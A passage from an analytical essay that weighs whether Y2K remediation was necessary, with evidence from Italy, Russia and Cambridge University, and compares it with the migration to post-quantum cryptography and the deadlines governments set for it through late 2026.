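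Another leap-year fault could appear only on the last day of the year. Hamre said the Pentagon would check on 31 December 2000 that systems that count days allowed for 366. A similar fault had stopped an aluminium plant at the end of 1996, the previous leap year. Its control system subtracted the number of days already counted from 366. On the 366th day it got zero, which it could not handle, and it shut down, damaging equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania used the same software, but the staff there heard about the failure in time to override the software by hand. The account Thomas quoted is inconsistent about the first plant's location, placing it in Western Australia and later in New Zealand. New Zealand is more plausible because midnight comes there before it comes to Tasmania, while Western Australia is behind Tasmania.

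Gartner expected the most failures in the middle of 2000, with a few continuing until 2003, because many programs run only at the end of a quarter or a financial year. The committee expected minor nuisances. By the time these programs ran, the people compiling lists had gone back to other work.

### How complete the record is

The committee's list overcounts failures in some respects. It mentions broken taxi meters in China twice and puts one Medicare delay under two headings. It also includes the bankruptcy of Lamonts, an American clothing chain that had slow sales and had spent $10 million on new tills and other equipment as part of its Y2K work. That spending was a cost of preparing for Y2K, not a computer failure. Some of the power cuts and telephone faults on the list may have been ordinary breakdowns that coincided with the date change.

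But the committee thought the list omitted far more incidents than it wrongly included. Organisations gained nothing by announcing faults they had fixed. Thirty-two countries, including Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Germany and Norway, reported no incidents on the International Y2K Cooperation Center's website, although news services reported some there. In Norway, for example, shop tills, cash machines and hospital X-ray equipment had failed. Senator Bennett told the Senate that many people abroad were embarrassed about their problems and some had later denied them.

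The International Y2K Cooperation Center agreed that many more faults had probably occurred without becoming public, but it defended relying on countries' own reports. It argued that national coordinators had almost always predicted the outcome better than outsiders, and that they were cautious because they would have to answer for a forecast that proved too optimistic. This is a fair defence of forecasts made before the rollover but not of reports made afterward, when a coordinator risked very little by leaving out a broken till. Some of the 32 may also have been honest by their own standards. An official whose job was to report on power, telephones and hospitals might not count a faulty prison door or parking meter as an incident.

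Surveys suggest that the lists missed many failures. The committee cited figures that about 5% of private firms in Britain had computer failures and more than 15% of small businesses in France had malfunctions, yet its British list has only eight entries apart from the survey. The surveys presumably counted trivial errors, such as an invoice dated 1900, so they are not evidence of hidden disasters. But they mean that neither side of the argument about the repairs can use the number of reported incidents to show how common the fault was.

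Military failures were even less likely to become public. Hamre said the satellite fault was the first time the Pentagon had reported a problem with such a system. According to CBS News, he said the Pentagon reported it because a Y2K bug had caused it and the Clinton administration had promised to be open about Y2K failures. Governments that had made no such promise would normally not have disclosed such a fault.

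A long blackout or a dead telephone network would have been very hard to hide, so the lack of reports of either is good evidence that neither happened. Wrong results are much easier to miss. The Sheffield laboratory found its error only because it audited its results. Without an audit, staff at another laboratory might never have noticed a similar mistake.

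## Italy, Russia and small firms: was the work necessary?

Countries that began repairs late and seemed to do little entered 2000 about as smoothly as the United States and Britain. Even people who had led the work were puzzled. Maggie Parent, who represented the bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter in the Global 2000 group, said the question of why was "plaguing all of us", according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a newspaper report from January 2000. Many small firms had also done nothing and suffered no obvious harm. If they could safely skip the repairs, others may have spent a lot of money unnecessarily.

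### What the work cost

The usual estimate of what the United States spent on Y2K repairs is about $100 billion, or about $365 for each resident, including $8.5 billion from the federal government. It comes from the Commerce Department, where *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999) put spending at around $30 billion a year since 1997. Other estimates, most of which the Senate special committee collected, vary widely.

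| Estimate from | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | $100 billion | |
| Gartner | $150–225 billion | |
| IDC, a market research firm | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | | $200 billion, private sector only |
| A Newsweek journalist | | $500 billion |
| Thomas | | $300–500 billion |

Thomas warned that his range was "not well evidenced", and the same is true of the other estimates. According to the Senate special committee, there was no agreed method for estimating costs. Many organisations counted their lines of code and allowed a dollar for each, although the real price eventually fell far below that. Some of the money paid for computers and software that owners would have bought a few years later anyway.

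Quiggin, the best-known critic of the spending, thought the official estimate of A$12 billion for Australia might be too high, because the federal government had worked more systematically than most of the economy and had spent only A$544 million. He deserves credit for raising this doubt, since a lower total would also mean less waste and so weaken his own criticism.

Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, reported that repairs typically cost a firm less than 1% of its operating revenue, and that converting computer systems to the euro cost three to six times as much.

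### What Italy, Russia and South Korea did

Italy announced its programme in January 1999. Franco Bassanini, a cabinet undersecretary, said, "I'm afraid we're starting this a little late" (The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'*). Italy's Y2K coordinator had no office, staff or budget for several months, and the whole government first met on the subject in August or September. In November Taskforce 2000, a British campaign group, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the rollover. When a United Nations-backed forecast suggested that Italy and Spain would be ready, an American analyst called the idea "ridiculous", according to Computerworld's *Y2K glitches likely, impact limited*.

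But when the Italian coordinator asked the main utilities about their progress, they told him they had already fixed the problem. Umpleby concluded that multinational companies had been working with Italian utilities and other important businesses, and that nobody had thought to tell the government.

The greatest worry about Russia was its power supply. In the spring of 1999, foreign officials learned that the computers monitoring nuclear reactors in Russia and Ukraine could not handle the year 2000. Operators might have to shut the reactors down, but a reactor core stays hot for months and needs electricity to pump cooling water. Coal and gas power stations could not supply both the reactors and the population, and their automatic controls had date faults too. American and European organisations helped local engineers repair the essential equipment, and staff ran the coal and gas stations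 by hand. Russia did skip some work elsewhere, as Nextgov reported that its Ministry of Defence had decided, for lack of time, to drop a certification process in which programmers checked every line of code.

There is less evidence about South Korea. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher, noticed that British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending nine-figure sums on repairs while similar companies in Korea and the Czech Republic, using similar equipment, did nothing. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) reasoned that the two groups could not both be right. South Korea as a whole probably did some work, because GAO had found its financial regulators checking banks. A few faults appeared there in January, in a heating system and a court's computers.

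The International Y2K Cooperation Center objected that the differences in effort were smaller than they looked. It published an index of spending in 50 countries, using telephone lines to adjust for the number of computers because nobody had a reliable count of them. Spending ranged widely, from $318 per line in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, but Italy did better than its reputation suggested. Thomas reported figures of $195 per line for the United States, $97 for Italy and $38 for Venezuela.

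However, those figures cover only 1999, by which time the early starters had already spent most of their money. IDC's total of $134 billion for the United States is about $780 per line, eight times Italy's figure for 1999. Italian firms must have spent something before that year, so the true gap was less than eightfold, but probably much more than twofold. But late starters paid far less for each repair, so spending is a poor guide to how much work a country did.

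### Quiggin's case for fixing on failure

Before the rollover, Quiggin wrote newspaper articles doubting the danger, and he set out his full argument in 2004. Computer faults are routine, he argued, and organisations have long experience of working around them. Critical equipment usually has a backup that does not depend on software, such as level-crossing barriers that drop if the power fails. Leap years had presumably caused date errors every four years since the 1960s, and he took the lack of publicity as a sign that these errors were minor. The aluminium plant that stopped on the last day of 1996 is a rare counterexample.

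Quiggin also used Gartner's forecast that only about 10% of Y2K failures would occur on 1 January 2000 itself, with 35% during 1999 and 55% later in 2000. 1999 was a kind of trial run, because financial programs process future dates and many organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999. On Gartner's figures, 2000 would bring a little under twice as many failures as 1999. Quiggin knew of no report that a critical system had failed in 1999, so his best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero, even if nobody did any more repairs.

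The arithmetic is sound, but 1999 could have passed without a critical failure by chance. Suppose that critical failures occur independently and that 35% of them fall in 1999. If eight or nine were expected in total, the chance of seeing none in 1999 would still be about 5% (e^(−0.35 × 8.5) ≈ 0.05). A quiet 1999 was therefore good evidence against dozens of critical failures in 2000, but weak evidence against five or six.

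The quiet year is harder to interpret. Owners had tried to repair the systems that would fail first, so many of the programs that had to handle 2000 dates early had already been repaired and tested. Quiggin pointed out that some of the organisations involved were poorly prepared, which helps his case, but he did not say how many. A control system that reads only the current date also cannot fail from the date change before it happens. A Gartner chart in the Senate special committee's final report showed embedded-system failures spiking at the rollover. For these systems, Quiggin had to rely on his separate argument that they seldom needed the date.

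Quiggin concluded that owners should have repaired a few mission-critical systems in advance and fixed most others only when they failed. He found support in the final report of Koskinen's council, which cited surveys showing that more than 70% of companies had experienced Y2K faults before the rollover. The public had heard about almost none of them. The council used this to explain why so few of America's 23 million small firms reported trouble. Quiggin replied that these firms must have been quite successful at fixing faults after they occurred.

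Whether waiting makes sense for a particular system depends on a comparison of costs. Let *c* be the cost of finding and repairing the fault in advance, *p* the chance that the system will otherwise fail, *r* the cost of repairing it then, and *d* the damage done in the meantime. An early repair is cheaper if

c < p × (r + d)

Suppose a shop could pay a consultant $2,000 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $3,000. It should wait, because its expected loss is $300. A bank that could spend $1 million to avoid a 50% chance of losing $100 million should make the repairs in advance. Waiting becomes more attractive as *r* falls, but if many systems failed in the same week, programmers would be scarce, and both *r* and *d* would rise.

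Fix on failure also depends on the owner noticing the failure and bearing its consequences. The Sheffield laboratory noticed nothing for 20 weeks, and the women it had misinformed suffered the harm. When small American shops did not install a free upgrade to their card software, their customers were charged twice. Brown and Campbell wrote before the rollover that a decision could be rational for a firm and still have bad effects on others. Quiggin's policy suits systems whose faults are obvious and mainly inconvenience their owners, which probably describes most systems in most small firms.

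### Sceptics inside a university and a treasury

Anderson reached a similar view of small organisations by examining Cambridge University, a collection of more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges. Their work included treating patients, running particle accelerators, flying aircraft and providing accommodation. He sat on the committee that prepared the university for 2000. At a seminar in July 1998, he put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5% and the chance of no measurable economic damage at only 20%.

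The departments sent in their inventories early in 1999, and most of their systems were fine. Many of the faulty ones only needed their date reset in January. Others, such as a heart monitor whose tape a doctor read immediately, would print a wrong date that nobody used. The university had to replace a few devices, including radiation counters, burglar alarms and door-entry systems. Anderson found no fault that would have caused a catastrophe if everyone had ignored it until January. For example, if an electronic door lock failed, a locksmith could fit an ordinary one in half an hour.

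Anderson concluded that most of the effort had been wasted and that the average small business owner who had done nothing was acting rationally. If anything, the returns exaggerated the problem, because some departments saw a chance to get new equipment, and one asked for a microwave oven. Anderson himself had taken precautions in 1996, when he bought a secluded country house with a wood stove and a well, partly in case of unrest. By December 1999 the well had broken, and he wasn't sure he would bother to fix it.

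Anderson's findings are unusually good evidence because he described the faults and their likely effects before anyone knew the outcome. But some of the university's systems would have failed without software patches, which manufacturers had supplied in time. These systems included all the affected major equipment, such as magnetic resonance scanners. The survey shows that a customer could safely do little when suppliers fixed their products, but it gives much less support to the idea that suppliers could have done little too. Anderson still worried about big firms, and thought a large bank might be unable to repair its central systems in time.

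Australia's Treasury expected the Year 2000 problem to have a small economic effect and thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence. In March 1999 the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade told the cabinet that up to half of the world's governments and companies might have at least one mission-critical failure, and that the total cost could reach $3.2 trillion. The Treasury called this submission "overly pessimistic" and was puzzled that it rated Germany and Japan as high risks, according to The Canberra Times, which reported on the cabinet papers when the National Archives released them.

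The Treasury was right, but for a different reason than Quiggin's. It argued that firms had time to arrange alternatives because the timing of Y2K, unlike that of most economic shocks, was "known precisely". This was a reason to expect preparation to work, but it did not imply that preparation was unnecessary.

### How the late starters got through

Officials most often attributed the quiet rollover abroad to other countries' lower dependence on computers. Koskinen gave this reason in an interview on 18 January 2000, which the Co-Intelligence Institute reposted. Similar reasoning predated the rollover. E-Commerce Times reported that the Cooperation Center had forecast only moderate effects, partly because most infrastructure made limited use of digital controls.

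Quiggin accepted this explanation for very poor countries but called it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He argued that if the usual account of the fault was right, countries with many old mainframes and programs should have had the worst trouble. His objection is convincing for offices and banks but less so for power and telephones, where a country could own many computers and still run its equipment with older controls or by hand. The Senate special committee admitted that little was known about how far other countries had automated such services. Deputy Defense Secretary Hamre also admitted that Pentagon analysts might have assumed that the rest of the world worked like the United States.

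Suppliers and multinationals did some of the work for the late starters. An article in The Conversation argued that suppliers released patches worldwide, so people who had not prepared benefited from other people's work. Only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that balance loads in power, water and gas networks, so a few companies' repairs could reach a large share of the world's utilities. Motorola spent $225 million on Y2K, part of which went to helping Asian suppliers find faults and supporting paging and radio networks in Italy over the New Year. Shell ran technical training and shared information about vulnerable equipment.

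Quiggin had two objections to the idea that late starters had "piggybacked" on American work. He thought it was inconsistent with the claim that engineers had to check huge numbers of devices individually. He also asked why Australia had not piggybacked too, if doing so worked.

Timing partly explains the inconsistency. In 1997 nobody knew which devices were faulty, so early starters had to check widely. By 1999 they had published much of what they had learned, and late starters could go straight to the vulnerable equipment. The International Y2K Cooperation Center called this "leapfrogging". His question about Australia is harder to answer. A small country that bought most of its technology abroad could probably have waited longer and paid less. But not every country could have waited, because somebody had to write the patches and find out which equipment needed them. In 1997 it was also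 risky to assume that others would finish in time.

The evidence of hidden repairs in Italy is suggestive but incomplete. Umpleby learned of the multinationals' role in late January 2000 at a California conference of Y2K managers, who had good reason to welcome an explanation that credited their profession. But multinationals had given American embassies a similar account in the autumn of 1999, before anyone knew the outcome. They said they had been working with local utilities, which were in good shape. The US government found this convincing enough to decide against evacuating Americans or moving large stocks of emergency supplies abroad. Still, a utility that said "it's been fixed" might have repaired a dangerous fault or found nothing worth repairing.

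Many late starters also used easier substitutes for repair. The Senate special committee wrote that most fixes abroad were temporary, made by setting computer clocks back. Other late starters switched to manual operation or shut equipment down for the night. According to one report at the California conference, electricity consumption on New Year's Eve was a third of its normal level. Some power equipment failed, but other plants had so much spare capacity that customers did not lose power.

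These explanations support the claim that the fault was real, but they do less to justify the full cost of the American programme. If setting back a clock and posting extra staff was enough for a power station in one country, an owner elsewhere could ask why his own had needed a complete overhaul. Part of the answer is that setting back the clock works better for a turbine than for an accounts department, where a computer set to 1972 would print the wrong date on every bill.

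### A poor natural experiment

IDC treated the countries that started late as a rough natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers cause similar groups to be treated differently. After the rollover it estimated that the world had overspent by $66–76 billion. Its research chief, John Gantz, said that Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam gave "a reasonably good fix" on what less preparation would have meant for the United States, Britain and Sweden (Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug ‘hype tax’, claim researchers*). Most of the excess, $40–50 billion, was for repairs. Another $19.9 billion was for contingency planning and $6.5 billion for extra New Year staff, according to Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?*.

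Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, called this flawed logic because those economies depended much less on technology. He compared the complaint to regretting a fire insurance premium because the house had not burned down (Barton, in *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers*). His objection to the choice of countries is fair. The insurance comparison is weaker, because an owner can pay too much for insurance, and IDC was disputing the amount spent.

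Besides effort, the countries differed in how much they relied on computers, how old their programs were and how readily they reported failures. Those most exposed to the fault also tended to start first and spend the most, so comparing their results with other countries' understates the benefit of the work. Heart medicine can look useless or harmful for the same reason when people who take it are compared with people who don't, because those who take it were sicker to begin with.

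Quiggin explained the gap in effort differently. He thought English-speaking countries spent more because alarming reports spread easily between them and because their courts made it risky to ignore a known danger. If he was right, effort varied partly for reasons unrelated to the technical risk, which makes the comparison fairer. Italy is a more useful comparison than Vietnam because its economy was closer to Britain's.

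Even a fair choice of countries would not solve the problem of shared repairs. A patch that an American customer demanded also protected the Italian customer who bought the same machine. Italy's experience can therefore show at most what happened when one country did less while others did a great deal. It cannot show what would have happened if nobody had written the patch.

Records of individual systems would separate the explanations better than national totals:

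| Explanation | What the records should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| The hazard was small | Unrepaired systems kept working, in rich countries and poor ones |
| Suppliers' patches protected late starters | Patched copies worked, and unpatched copies of the same product failed |
| Late starters depended less on computers | Unrepaired systems failed, but few services stopped |
| Late starters worked fast at the end | Many repairs in the last months of 1999 |
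| Set-back clocks and manual operation hid the fault | Faults appeared once owners restored the date or the automatic controls |

Nobody appears to have collected such records across countries, and most of them are probably gone. The closest substitutes are tests that owners ran before making repairs. The food company Kraft, for example, tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates, of which 4%, or about three, had a date fault. Thomas cited the case to show the danger, since Kraft would have had to stop any production line it could not monitor. But about 829 of the controllers had no date fault, which is useful to know when deciding how much to spend on testing more controllers.

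### Three different claims about necessity

People who disagree about whether the work was necessary are often discussing different claims. The claim that **the fault was real** is the easiest to settle, and no serious critic denied that programs with two-digit years would make errors. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the fault would have stopped the Rapier anti-aircraft missile system from firing. Visa found that about 10% of card terminals could not handle cards expiring after 1999, and asked banks to stop issuing such cards for a while.

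There is also good evidence that repairing critical systems was worth it. In 1986 Anderson worked for a British bank that was about to spend four years installing new accounting software. His manager noticed that the software used two-digit years and would start to fail in 1999, first for 180-day deposits, then for 90-day deposits and finally for ordinary current accounts. The directors refused to reconsider, and the manager resigned. The bank later spent a fortune on repairs, since it could hardly go back to keeping customers' accounts on paper.

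Thomas also cited an error on BP's oil platforms that would have caused significant disruption. BP reportedly said that finding it justified the company's entire Y2K programme. Thomas heard this from his own consultants, who had found the error, so his account of the remark may be slightly inaccurate. But Quiggin does not dispute the general point. His retrospective 25 years after the rollover, *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?*, exempted mission-critical systems from its criticism and told readers who had worked on them that their repairs had been a success.

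The weakest claim is that the last part of the spending was worth it. Anderson's survey counts against it, as do the Air Force's checks on systems nobody needed. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, which pushed customers into buying replacements. One computer manager told Computerworld that after he objected to the cost, his superiors reprimanded him and he went back to writing "double-contingency plans". Hurried replacements also did harm. Thomas was an expert witness in the case of an Australian utility whose new system could not issue accurate bills or collect direct debits. The utility ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it.

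The size of this last part is uncertain. IDC coined the term "hype tax" for the excess, but its estimate of worldwide overspending is between a fifth and a quarter of its own figure for total spending, which implies that most of the money was well spent. Quiggin would put the waste much higher, at most of what organisations spent specifically on Y2K compliance. He gave no figure for the damage that repairs had prevented, so his estimate is also a judgement.

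The Senate special committee judged the claims together, concluding that "the level of effort was justified" and that the public and private spending had been necessary. It based this on the alarming evidence from 1998 and early 1999. That evidence was a good reason to start repairs and finish the critical ones, but a weaker reason to keep spending at the same rate throughout 1999, when American organisations spent around $30 billion and test results were becoming steadily more reassuring. The committee did not compare the cost with an estimate of the harm avoided, so it had little basis for concluding that the last few billion dollars were necessary.

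### Why successful prevention looks like a false alarm

A quiet New Year is to be expected both if repairs removed a serious danger and if the danger was small all along. Someone who considered these two possibilities equally likely beforehand should therefore still consider them equally likely afterward.

In practice the quiet rollover was slightly informative, because few people had been sure that the repairs would work. Joe Weiss of the electricity industry's research institute told the California conference that his colleagues had been fairly confident about the power grid but "might have missed something". Suppose the chance of a rollover as quiet as the real one was 50% if the danger was serious and repairs were extensive, and 95% if the danger was small. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would then favour the small danger by almost two to one. These percentages are invented,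 and others would give a different answer, but the example shows why the calm in countries with few repairs mattered so much to the sceptics, and why the hidden repairs in Italy matter so much to their opponents.

Managers' incentives made it less likely that anyone would find out whether the work was necessary. As Quiggin observed, a manager who argued for fix on failure would get little credit for saving money and a lot of blame if something broke. Repairing everything was safer, because the manager could always attribute a quiet New Year to his work. Terry Holzer, who ran an electricity cooperative in Montana, thought the preparations were "somewhat of an overkill" but said he made them anyway because of his responsibility to customers and the fear of a lawsuit (Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Despite early smooth sailing, experts say the bug will still bite*).

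Afterward, the people in charge did not want to learn that they had wasted money, and everyone else had lost interest. Australia's official account of its A$12 billion effort was 17 pages long and did not try to weigh costs against benefits. David Feyrer, who led the Y2K project at the research company Sarnoff, said he did not know whether skipping the work would have caused a major breakdown. Alan Wallach, a former IBM programmer whose book called Y2K a hoax, replied that people had known but "didn't ask the right people" (Sherwood (2000), in *Y2K: The Post Mortems*).

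In a survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers soon after the rollover, 63% thought Y2K had been mostly hype. Thomas complained that people now cite Y2K as a reason to ignore experts on other dangers, such as climate change, and he considered this completely the wrong lesson. He conceded that suppliers, consultants and headline writers had exaggerated the threat, but thought some of this had been necessary to get people to act. That may be true, but the exaggeration also made the warnings look more like a false alarm when the New Year passed quietly, because people compared the outcome with the disaster they had heard about rather than the smaller one engineers expected.

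Quiggin proposed that in future cases governments appoint someone to argue officially against the prevailing view, as the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate" once did against candidates for sainthood, and that they evaluate large preventive programmes afterwards. He doubted that either measure would have stopped the overspending on Y2K, but thought they might have reduced it and moved some of the money into general disaster preparation.

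## Replacing encryption before quantum computers: a deadline set by policy

A large enough quantum computer would break the public-key encryption that protects most communication, but nobody knows when one will exist. The date is in dispute, whereas the dispute over Y2K was about how much work to do before a date that everyone accepted.

Public-key encryption lets two computers with no shared secret agree on one over an open network, a step called key establishment. They then use the secret to scramble their messages. Digital signatures use similar mathematics to prove who sent a message or wrote a program. Both depend on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. RSA, one of the two common systems, depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number, and the other, elliptic-curve cryptography, on a different problem. In 1994 the mathematician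 Peter Shor worked out how a quantum computer could solve both problems quickly.

Experts surveyed by the Global Risk Institute put the odds of a quantum computer able to break current encryption within ten years at 28% to 49%, according to *AI Encryption Warning*, a blog post by the security company Hive Systems. In 2019 researchers estimated that breaking a standard RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and in 2025 Google researchers cut the estimate to under a million. The new estimate makes the hazard look larger, whereas each new round of evidence about embedded chips in 1999 had made that hazard look smaller.

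The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, new algorithms that run on ordinary computers and that neither ordinary nor quantum computers are known to break. NIST published the first standards in the summer of 2024. System owners must now find and replace every use of the old algorithms, a task much like Y2K remediation.

### Harm that starts before the machine exists

A spy who cannot read an encrypted message today can store a copy and decrypt it once a quantum computer is available. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, wrote in December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. Replacing the encryption later does not protect the copies they already have.

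Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, put the problem as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years the migration will take, and *z* the years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. It is already too late to protect everything if

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for 10 years and needs 8 years to replace its encryption, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 15 years. Records the hospital sends under the old encryption in year 8 must stay secret until year 18, but they will become readable in year 15. Any record sent that way after year 5 will also become readable too soon.

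If the machine arrives in 20 years instead, the hospital has two years to spare. The hospital is safe only if the machine takes at least 18 years to arrive, and no expert can say with any confidence whether it will. The hospital can do little about *x* and nothing about *z*, but it can shorten *y*. With a five-year migration, it would just be safe even if the machine arrived in year 15. If the machine arrives in year 8, though, some of the records the hospital sends today will be exposed however fast it migrates, because they need to stay secret for 10 years.

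For Y2K, *x* was effectively zero and *z* was known from the calendar, so an owner only had to ask whether the repairs would take longer than the time left. Digital signatures are similar in one respect, since nobody can forge one with a machine that does not exist yet. But a device may check its software updates with a signature algorithm that is built into its hardware and that its owner can never change, so migrating a device that will be used for 20 years can take all 20. NSA warned that buying such equipment now could mean expensive replacement later.

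### Choosing a date

Replacing encryption has no natural deadline, so governments set their own. In May 2022 the White House made 2035 the target for moving federal systems to post-quantum cryptography (Mabey 2024, *NIST's Urgent Call*). Other authorities and some companies have since added dates. The table combines the American government's dates with those in Hive Systems' post, FBK's *NIST, NCCoE, NSA*, and TechRadar's *The quantum countdown*, an opinion piece by an executive at a network-monitoring company.

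| Date | Set by | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | NSA | New purchases for national security systems must support the new algorithms |
| 2029 | Google | The company's own migration |
| End of 2030 | White House | Key establishment in the most sensitive civilian federal systems |
| End of 2030 | NSA | Removal of national security equipment that cannot support the new algorithms |
| After 2030 | NIST | Old algorithms deprecated |
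| 2031 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Highest-priority migrations |
| End of 2031 | White House | Digital signatures in the most sensitive civilian federal systems |
| End of 2031 | NSA | New algorithms mandatory in national security systems, with some exceptions |
| 2034 | G7 | Migration |
| 2035 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Full migration |
| After 2035 | NIST | Old algorithms disallowed |

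"Deprecated" means an organisation may keep using an algorithm but accepts the risk. "Disallowed" means it may no longer use the algorithm under NIST's standards.

Mosca's inequality gives a way to judge these dates. If an organisation finishes its migration in year *D*, the last message it sends under the old encryption must stay secret until *D* + *x*. A 2035 deadline therefore protects ten-year secrets only if no quantum computer can break the old encryption before 2045, and a 2030 deadline only if none can before 2040. Given the odds in the expert survey, the 2035 date was a considerable risk for anyone with long-lived secrets. Officials presumably accepted that risk because of how long they expected the work to take.

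Key establishment should change before signatures, because only key establishment protects secrets that somebody can copy now. The White House set the deadline for key establishment a year before the one for signatures.

### The revisions of 2026

President Trump brought the American deadline forward on 22 June 2026 in an executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026). The new date applies to "high value assets" and "high impact" systems, whose compromise would do the most damage. The law firm Skadden (2026) described the change as moving the 2035 deadline to 2030 for key parts of the migration. The order sets no date for other systems, but Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that agencies still have until 2035 to finish. The order's stated reasons were the prospect of large quantum computers and the risk that adversaries are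 collecting data now, both of which officials had known about for years.

Microsoft also brought its timetable forward around the beginning of July (Muncaster, 2026, *Microsoft Accelerates Quantum-Safe Push with New Timeline*). By September, rules in Australia, the European Union and the United States were converging on 2030, though with different priorities (Gayton, 2026, *Post-quantum regulations converge on 2030*). In October, the consultant Marin Ivezic counted 162 migration milestones in 24 jurisdictions and observed that regulators keep setting earlier dates (2026, *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*).

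NIST published its final timetable on 27 October, in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). It will still disallow the old algorithms after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026), but it tightened the earlier stage. The 2024 draft, whose table the energy standards board NAESB reproduced, would have deprecated only the shorter keys after 2030. The final version deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). This makes sense because lengthening a key, which works well against ordinary computers, gives little protection against a quantum computer.

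That timetable was out of date within six weeks. On 2 December, NSA and two other federal offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but said the government had sped up the migration further. The same day, NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately, and eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed faster migration. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, told Newsweek that such a warning from NSA was "quite rare" (Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

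On 3 December NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST also promised a new, faster timetable for phasing out the old algorithms.

Nobody has said publicly what the companies found. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda noticed that NSA wanted operators to list their 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, but still tolerated a larger curve and RSA for some purposes, and he inferred that the smaller curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought (Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replied that NSA's 2025 guidance already specified the same larger algorithms, so NSA would have used this wording with or without a new attack. Hurst's objection weakens the inference about which algorithm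 is affected, but it does not account for the joint announcement by three federal offices that something in current use is less secure than before. Soghoian also reported that the security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that one of the 256-bit curves was "broken", a word cryptographers may use for an attack nobody can yet carry out.

If Valsorda is right, the attack runs on ordinary computers, and guesses about quantum hardware were the wrong basis for a deadline. The migration would still help, because the new algorithms replace the suspect ones, but that would be luck, since officials chose them to stop a different attack.

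In late November the AI company Anthropic published research that raised concerns about lattices, the mathematical structures that underlie the main post-quantum standards. A group of 21 independent cryptographers judged the attack it described theoretical, according to Hive Systems, and NIST said it remained confident in its standards. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

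A program that stores four-digit years is safe from the date fault for another eight thousand years, but nobody can give a similar assurance about an encryption algorithm. NSA therefore asked for "cryptographic agility", meaning equipment with enough memory and processing power to accept another algorithm later. Organisations can also use a hybrid, which combines an old algorithm with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. The consultancy Encryption Consulting noted that NIST's 2035 ban does not cover such combinations. For systems that cannot change yet, NSA suggested longer RSA keys as a stopgap. Like windowing, the cheap Y2K repair, longer keys would work for a limited period, but unlike a window they have no known expiry date.

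### How far the work has got

No public data on the encryption migration is comparable to the quarterly counts that OMB collected for Y2K. The surveys that vendors quote mostly measure attitudes. TechRadar's piece, for example, reported that 87% of organisations were concerned about adversaries storing data to decrypt later, which does not show how many had acted.

The best figures come from web traffic. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of it, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic reaching its network used post-quantum key establishment. This is impressive progress for a hazard with no date. It was possible because a few browser makers and network companies could update the software at both ends of the connection, much as patches from a few suppliers protected many late starters before 2000. But the figure covers only key establishment between a visitor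 and Cloudflare. Almost all websites still used the old signatures to prove their identity. The figure also excludes private networks, old equipment and stored archives, where owners have to do the work themselves.

The federal government is at an earlier stage. Trump's June order gave agencies 30 days to name someone to lead the migration, and gave OMB 90 days to issue guidance requiring agencies to review their inventories and submit plans. NIST must start a pilot migration of some of its own systems by December 2026 and finish it by the end of 2027. In September the G7 was still urging organisations to begin with an inventory of where they use encryption (eSecurity Planet, *G7 Urges Organizations to Start Post-Quantum Migration Now*, 2026). Most of this work falls within the awareness and assessment phases of GAO's five-phase model for Y2K.

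By comparison, half of the executive branch's mission-critical systems were ready for 2000 in August 1998, and 79% were ready in February 1999, according to OMB's March report. The electricity industry had repaired and tested 44% of its systems by November 1998 and over 99% by the following August. But these figures all come from the last two years before the rollover, and the encryption effort started earlier relative to its deadline. The June 2026 order came four and a half years before its first deadline, which is equivalent to mid-1995 for Y2K. OMB set up its first small committee that year, and Clinton signed his own order with less than two years left.

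The required pace is not extreme either. Federal agencies' Year 2000 repairs advanced by about five percentage points a month between August 1998 and February 1999. Replacing the encryption in every sensitive system by the end of 2030, starting from none in June 2026, would take a little under two points a month, or nearly three if agencies wait for NIST's pilot to finish. The comparison is rough because the 1998 figures describe the last stretch of work that had begun years before, and because changing encryption sometimes means changing hardware. It also assumes that 2030 is early enough, which is less certain than the deadline of 1 January 2000 was.

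### Whether a chosen deadline binds

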